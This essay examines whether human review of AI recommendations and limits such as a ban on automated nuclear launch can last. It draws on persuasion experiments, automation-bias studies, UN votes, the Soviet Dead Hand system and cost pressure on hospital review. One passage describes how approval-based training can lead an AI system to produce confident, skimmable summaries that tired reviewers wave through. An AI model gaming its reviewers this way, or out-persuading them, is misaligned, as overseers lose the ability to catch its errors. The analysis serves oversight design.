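People seem to think an AI that only advises is safer than one that acts. When Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose among AI advisers for everyday tasks, 12% of the choices were to consult none of them. The share rose to 38% when the adviser would act on the person's behalf. This extra caution makes sense if people weigh the advice for themselves, but a very persuasive adviser might get much the same result as one that is allowed to act.

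*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people that measured how persuasive current models are. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

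In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners couldn't tell which claims were false, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

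These effects fade. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring in politics, where people can change their minds before they vote. But it doesn't help an engineer who is persuaded to approve closing an oxygen valve, because the valve will close long before the effect fades.

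Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, and the listeners were survey participants, not experts reviewing a recommendation in their own field, so the experiments don't show that a hospital's system would talk doctors into bad decisions. But developers may create a similar pressure without meaning to. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if training treats approval as success, a system can learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would approve more of them, and further training would reinforce the habit. A self-fulfilling forecast has a related effect, since it also works by influencing the people who read it.

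Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital could take an easy precaution by limiting how much its system writes in support of each recommendation and not letting it reply when a doctor rejects the recommendation.

### The critics' conclusion

Some critics conclude that having a person in the loop can make little practical difference. Mitchell and colleagues cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, and others to support the point that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Rules that require oversight often list the overseer's duties, such as interpreting outputs and stepping in when necessary, without addressing whether she can realistically perform them.

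The person who approves a bad recommendation may still take the blame for it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 called this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, a person in a complicated automated system may absorb the responsibility when the system fails.

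Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" weakens the argument that someone should answer for irreversible decisions. If a doctor has to review 40 recommendations in an hour, approves them all, and one harms a patient, the hospital has given the patient's family someone to blame, while the people who set his workload go unnoticed.

The Straits Times article goes further and claims that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence. That could happen if the reviewer's presence makes other people less careful. Suppose reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous recommendations, and the hospital relies on them enough to accept a system that makes 20% more errors. The amount of harm is then

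1.2 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.04

times what it would have been with the better system and no reviewers, so patients end up slightly worse off.

None of this shows that the system should act alone. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers and employers should take the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and they reject the hope that well-behaved AI will soon make oversight unnecessary.

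### Making review work better

Most proposals for better review are sensible, but few come with measurements. One proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the advice. This should stop the recommendation from anchoring her, and it leaves a record of how often the advice changed her mind. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first, and in about 7% of assessments they still gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. The figure might have been higher if they had seen the advice first, but nobody in the comparison did.

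Another proposal is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers catch errors independently, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their individual chances of missing it. The table shows the average number of catastrophic recommendations, out of ten, that get past one, two or three reviewers.

| Catch rate of each reviewer | One reviewer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
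| 13.6% | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Adding reviewers helps a great deal when each one is already good at catching bad recommendations, but very little when they are poor at it. Real reviewers also aren't independent, because they see the same screen and the same persuasive reasons, and each may check less carefully knowing that someone else is checking too. Mitchell and colleagues mention an additional review for consequential actions, but they don't measure its effect.

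Reviewers might also do better with fewer decisions and more time for each. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, as does the greater care people take over plans. The decline also casts doubt on the estimate that 83 people could review 8,000 irreversible actions a day at five minutes each. Each person would face about 96 decisions a day, and the testers who did so badly had seen 50 or more. Those testers were answering quick requests in the middle of other work, so reviewers with five minutes for each decision might well do better, but a company would be unwise to assume so without testing it.

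Showing people cues about an AI's accuracy is one of the few remedies researchers have tested in a randomized trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated six cases alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The size of the benefit is uncertain, and some of it comes from the extra models rather than from better human judgement, so the light would be green for wrong advice if all the models shared the same misconception.

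Explaining the AI's reasoning is a more popular remedy, but there is less evidence that it works. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can even make things worse, as the supporting citations did.

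Reviewers could keep up their skills by regularly doing the work without the system. The Straits Times notes that airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for this reason. A hospital might have each doctor set doses unaided one day a week. The hospital would lose the system's help on those days, but it would learn how well its doctors do alone, which it needs to know in case the system fails.

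Planted errors could both give reviewers practice and measure their catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest slipping known mistakes into an agent's output and treating missed ones as a signal that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. The mistakes must be harmless if a reviewer approves them, as they were in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text on the screen changed. Reviewers can also get prompt feedback on planted errors, which they seldom get on rare disasters. But showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 would take over a year at one planted error each working day, because by the rule of three she would have to catch 300 in a row.

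### What a weak reviewer still provides

A reviewer who catches almost no errors can still limit the damage by slowing the system down. Suppose an update gives the hospital's system a flaw that makes every dose it recommends fatal. Without needing approval, it could change every patient's dose within minutes. A doctor who approves every recommendation but spends five minutes on each gets through only 12 an hour. Patients would die, but nurses would probably raise the alarm before she had approved a hundred.

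The doctor's review also delays action. While a recommendation waits in her queue, a pharmacist might spot the mistake, or a new laboratory result might arrive. She can also refuse for reasons other than her own assessment of the advice. If a nurse phones to say that the patient has already had the drug, the doctor can decline the recommendation even if she would never have found the error herself. If people suspect that the whole system has gone wrong, reviewers can stop approving its recommendations, and no more will be carried out.

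Software could provide some of the protection that comes from slow human review, at lower cost. A program can hold every dose change for half an hour, or allow no more than 12 an hour, without the fatigue or blame that human reviewers face. A hospital that values its reviewers mainly for slowing changes down should consider whether a timer would work as well, though a timer can't answer a nurse's call.

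Acting slowly helps less when a single action can cause a catastrophe. A limit of one valley a year wouldn't protect a town if the first valley the water company floods has poison in its soil. In such cases, the reviewer has to get that one decision right. She may also have the best chance of doing so, because she can spend weeks on it, order her own tests, and form a view before she reads the system's recommendation. The experiments gave people a few minutes for each decision, and often less, so they are poor evidence of how well she would do.

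## Whether a permanent limit can survive competition

A reviewer who spends weeks on one decision is expensive, and competitors may act without waiting for review. Gwern argued that owners will drop the approval step for this reason, and armed forces feel a similar temptation when they fear that an enemy will move first. A limit is permanent only if people keep it even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

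Barring AI from launching nuclear weapons is a good first test of whether a permanent limit can survive competition. The stakes are extremely high, nobody can undo a launch, and governments agree on this limit more widely than on almost any other limit on AI.

### What governments have said about nuclear launch

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point. The quoted sentence doesn't define human control, and it was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

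A year later, the UN General Assembly tried to turn such statements into a general rule, though it can't compel states to follow one. In Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare in published policies that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons.

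The resolution passed on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

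| State | Vote on Resolution 80/23 | Statement on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Joint statement with China, 2024 |
| China | Abstained | Joint statement with the United States, 2024 |
| United Kingdom, France | Against | Long-standing policy, noted in the resolution |
| Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | None noted in the resolution |
| India | Did not vote against | Statement to the UN, October 2026 |
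| Pakistan | Did not vote against | None noted in the resolution |

Britain and France voted against a resolution that mentions their own policy with approval, so a vote against it wasn't a vote for letting computers launch missiles. Their votes suggest that these governments would rather make the promise themselves than have the Assembly demand it, which leaves each free to withdraw it.

India has said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). With the 2024 joint statement and the Anglo-French policy, five of the nine nuclear-armed states are on record for human control. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments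 have found it relatively easy to disavow letting a computer launch missiles by itself, but haven't formally committed to renouncing it.

### The Shenzhen summit

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, a formal commitment looked possible. The South China Morning Post reported that American, Russian and Chinese officials were discussing the role of AI in nuclear command and control, and might reach an agreement at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* relayed the report, in which an unnamed source said the three countries could find consensus on the issue.

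Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met on November 19. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. In the last, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) found that the three governments' versions differ mainly in the order of the names, so none of them seems to have published a fuller text.

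Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

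This understanding covers far more than the one from Lima, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, and that they have not decided which actions are "major". An officer who wanted to automate the defence of a port could read Bessent's words as a ban or as permission.

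A written treaty might not have lasted either. New START, which capped the deployed strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House blames the lapse on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's nuclear buildup. Although the treaty had only two parties, its limit became hard to renew when a third country's arsenal grew.

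### Who controls the warning

A promise to keep the nuclear launch decision with a person still allows AI to be used for many other tasks. In an interview, Scharre and Depp (2026), who study military AI, said that adding AI to nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now. Work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, while the department concentrates on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

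Early warning is a more tempting use of AI because a president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond. A Lawfare podcast summarizes the argument that AI could help by picking out a threat from noisy data faster than people can and by giving the president a list of possible responses. Detecting the threat would make the AI an observer and listing responses would make it a recommender, so neither use would break a promise to leave the launch decision to people.

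*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes two Soviet episodes that show why these lower roles still matter. In the first, on September 26, 1983, an early warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning a computer error and didn't report it up the chain of command. If he had, the Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation at once.

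The other episode involved VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased estimates contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. VRYAN couldn't launch anything, but its assessments still helped move the Soviet Union closer to war.

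Better warning systems should produce fewer false alarms, but people may also question them less. For example, if an old system raises ten false alarms in a decade and officers dismiss 99% of them, an average of 0.1 reach the country's leader. If a new system raises only one, but officers have come to trust it and dismiss only 80% of its false alarms, an average of 0.2 reach the leader, twice as many as before. These figures are invented, but earlier experiments found that reviewers miss many errors in advice that is usually right. Training a warning system is also difficult because there is hardly any real data on nuclear war.

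The wording of a promise determines whether it covers this problem. The Lima statement is about the decision to use the weapons. The British and French policy covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which would include a warning like the one Petrov received. Resolution 80/23 is broader still and covers whole command and communications systems. But a broader promise restricts more useful work and gives a government more reason to interpret it loosely.

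Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must remain with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The limit would then formally remain in place but no longer keep those decisions with people, even though no government had decided to abandon it.

### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union came close to automating a launch. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to ensure that the country could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once somebody had switched the system on, it worked in three steps:

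1. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
3. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter would arguably have complied with the Lima statement, because a person still made the last decision. But the system had already determined who that person was and given him an overwhelming reason to believe his country was under attack.

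In 2019 two American writers on defence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need something similar. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy who thought he could destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation might be tempted to try. They proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which would make retaliation certain enough to deter such an attack.

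The argument depends on how likely an attack is without the system. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and guaranteed retaliation would cut it by a tenth. The system would then prevent one attack every 10,000 years on average, so it would do more harm than good if it started a war by mistake more often than that. By the rule of three, showing that it is safe enough would take about 30,000 years of operation without a false launch.

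If the leaders of a country with a small and vulnerable arsenal think the chance of attack is 1 in 50 each year, and that automation would halve it, they would expect the system to prevent one attack a century. They might therefore accept a much less reliable machine than a country with a secure arsenal would, though even that level of reliability would take 300 years to demonstrate. A permanent limit on automated launch is therefore most at risk in countries that fear losing their weapons before they can use them.

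Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike reduce the temptation to automate retaliation. If some of a country's missiles are on submarines that an enemy can't find, its surviving leaders can wait for the facts and still retaliate, so they gain very little from a computer that can launch missiles in seconds. The country still needs someone alive with the authority to give the order, but it can prepare for this by naming successors in advance.

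States also face less pressure to copy a rival here than in most arms races. If Russia automated its missile launches, automating American launches too would not deter Russia any better. It would add the risk of a false American launch to the risk of a false Russian one, and a mistake by either system could trigger the other with no person in between to question it.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

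A government might also automate its launches to win a confrontation. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive but warn that a country could use an automated system to support aggression.

Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out against another nuclear power would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can win, because he can no longer swerve. Leaders have tried weaker versions of this, such as making public threats or delegating launch authority to officers, but a person still has to choose to launch. A computer programmed to fire would do so even when firing is irrational.

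In three survey experiments in Britain, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would be more convincing. All participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. He then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

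The first study had 800 members of the public, about half of whom saw each explicit threat. The second, with about 1,060 people, was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third had 117 members of parliament, who saw both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself.

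| Study | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points fewer would support defying it | No significant difference |

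The MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat, even though they thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either one (39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the other). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought the system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

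How much the automation added also depends on the measure. Compared with the vague warning, the automated threat cut the share of MPs who would support defying Putin by 13.3 percentage points, and most of that difference seems to come from the automation. But on the full seven-point scale, the automated threat raised opposition to defying him by 0.56 points, of which only 0.18 came from the automation and the rest from making the threat explicit.

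These results come from a survey about an imaginary war. A real cabinet would have advisers, allies and days to argue, and might doubt that the system existed. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz interpret their null result on credibility among MPs as a sign that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited, and they don't recommend that any country build such a system. Still, a leader looking for an advantage could find some encouragement in their figures, which makes a purely voluntary limit look fragile.

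Explicit threats also worked against the country that made them. In the first study, they made the British public more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Automating the threat didn't significantly add to either effect. So if a leader had already decided to make an explicit threat, automating it would provoke little more resistance from the public he was threatening.

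The proposals in the War on the Rocks article, as summarized by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, include forces that can survive a first strike, a binding international ban on automated launch that countries also write into their own laws, and NATO exercises in responding to an automated threat. The article also warns that a government might falsely claim to have an automated launch system, because uncertainty alone could make an enemy back down.

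The possibility of bluffing makes a ban harder to verify, but a treaty could strengthen the ban by prohibiting governments from claiming to have an automated launch system, as well as from building one. A threat can't coerce anyone who hasn't heard it, so any government that used the claim as a threat would break the treaty in public, and other countries would know without inspecting its software.

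### When waiting loses the battle

Speed matters more in most military decisions than in a nuclear launch. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds and an officer needs 60 to approve the ship's defences. A navy that requires her approval will lose the ship. If an enemy then develops a missile that arrives in 20 seconds, even an officer who has learned to decide in 30 will be too late. The rule puts the navy at a greater disadvantage each time the enemy improves, and the navy can't prevent that by keeping its own promises.

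Liao told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. If both sides believe that speed wins battles, the understanding Bessent described will be much harder to keep than the one from Lima. Each government may automate even if it would prefer that people on both sides approve every attack, because it fears being the only one that waits for approval.

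The exception for emergencies covers defending a ship, but it can expand. Software allowed to shoot down a missile might next be allowed to destroy the launcher, then the aircraft that carries the launchers, then the airfield. Each extension saves time, and none of them clearly marks the end of the limit.

Perry World House is more hopeful about the pace of change. It argues that AI's progress matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it into training and routines, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years. It adds that many standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Both points help with writing an agreement, but they don't reduce the advantage a country might gain by breaking it.

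### Cost pressure in civilian work

Civilian competition is less dangerous but more constant. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite as a warning about speed, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though the market recovered. A society can perhaps tolerate an occasional failure like this, and asking traders to go back to approving every order by hand would not work.

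Hospitals compete too, and the cost of review gives them a reason to weaken it. Suppose doctors cost $100 an hour at the hospital with 300 dose changes a day. If they spend five minutes on each change, review takes 25 hours of their time a day and costs about $910,000 a year. A competing hospital with the same workload and hourly cost that spends only 30 seconds on each change pays about $91,000. It saves about $820,000 a year and can still tell its patients that a doctor approves every dose.

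Many limits are more likely to weaken gradually than to be openly repealed. A manager can give each doctor a few more recommendations to review every year, until approval is a formality, without ever arguing that the system should act alone.

Whether a hospital gains by breaking a rule depends on what happens if it does:

breaking the rule pays if saving > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the law requires five minutes for each review and fines a hospital $1 million for a year of hurried ones. If inspectors catch 5% of offending hospitals, the expected penalty is $50,000, far less than the saving. If the software records how long each recommendation was on the screen, and inspectors can catch 95% of offenders, the expected penalty rises to $950,000, which is more than the saving. The record can't prove that a doctor thought about the dose, since she could leave the screen open and do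 something else, but it removes the hospital's financial reason to give her no time.

A law also removes the competitive disadvantage of careful review if every hospital in the country has to meet the same standard. Without such a law, a hospital that reviews carefully has higher costs than its rivals and may lose money until it stops. A national standard works well for services that people buy close to home, but less well when a company can move its software to a place with looser rules. Governments can also lift their own limits to attract an industry or fill a shortage, as Utah did when it agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules for Doctronic.

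Cost pressure is much weaker for rare decisions. If the engineer spends a day on each of the chemical plant's ten irreversible decisions, her time costs only $8,000 a year at the same $100 an hour. Delay might cost the plant more if production stops while she thinks, but it can usually schedule such work in advance.

### What makes a limit last

A permanent limit is more likely to last if few parties have to keep it. Suppose each party has a 1% chance of abandoning the limit in any year, independently of the others. With nine parties, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is 0.99^9, or about 91%. With 1,000 companies, it is about 0.004%. But even nine parties have only a 16% chance of all keeping it for 20 years, so a small group isn't enough. Real governments also don't act independently. One breach makes the next more likely if the other governments feel threatened by it.

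How much a single breach matters depends on which decision the AI was barred from making. If one hospital in a thousand stops reviewing its doses, it puts its own patients at risk, and the other 999 can carry on as before. But a nuclear power that automates its launches badly may endanger everyone, including countries that kept the limit.

New START had only two parties, so the number of parties alone can't explain its end. A limit's survival probably depends more on whether breaking it brings an advantage that a rival has to match. Governments tend to believe that extra warheads bring such an advantage. Automated launch brings much less of one to a country whose forces can survive a first strike. This is a better reason to expect the limit on automated launch to last than any of the statements from Lima or Shenzhen.

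A limit is also easier to maintain when others can detect a breach, which is hard with nuclear launch. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but it can't show whether a person or a program gives the final order. Hospital software can keep a log for inspectors, but no nuclear power is likely to give its rivals the logs of its command system. Other countries may never learn of an automated system unless the government that has it announces it to frighten someone.

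Physical separation makes a limit harder to remove. If the limit is only a software setting, one administrator can remove it in a minute, perhaps during a crisis. If no cable connects the computer to the launch controls, someone has to design, install and test one. That takes time, involves people who may object, and leaves evidence that an inspector could find if ever allowed in.

The same approach is much easier in a factory. A chemical company can let an AI system recommend when to open a dangerous valve, and fit the valve with a handwheel and no motor. A later manager who wants the system to open it will have to order a motor, shut down part of the plant and explain the expense. She may succeed, so even this limit isn't strictly permanent, but she can't remove it just to get through a busy week.
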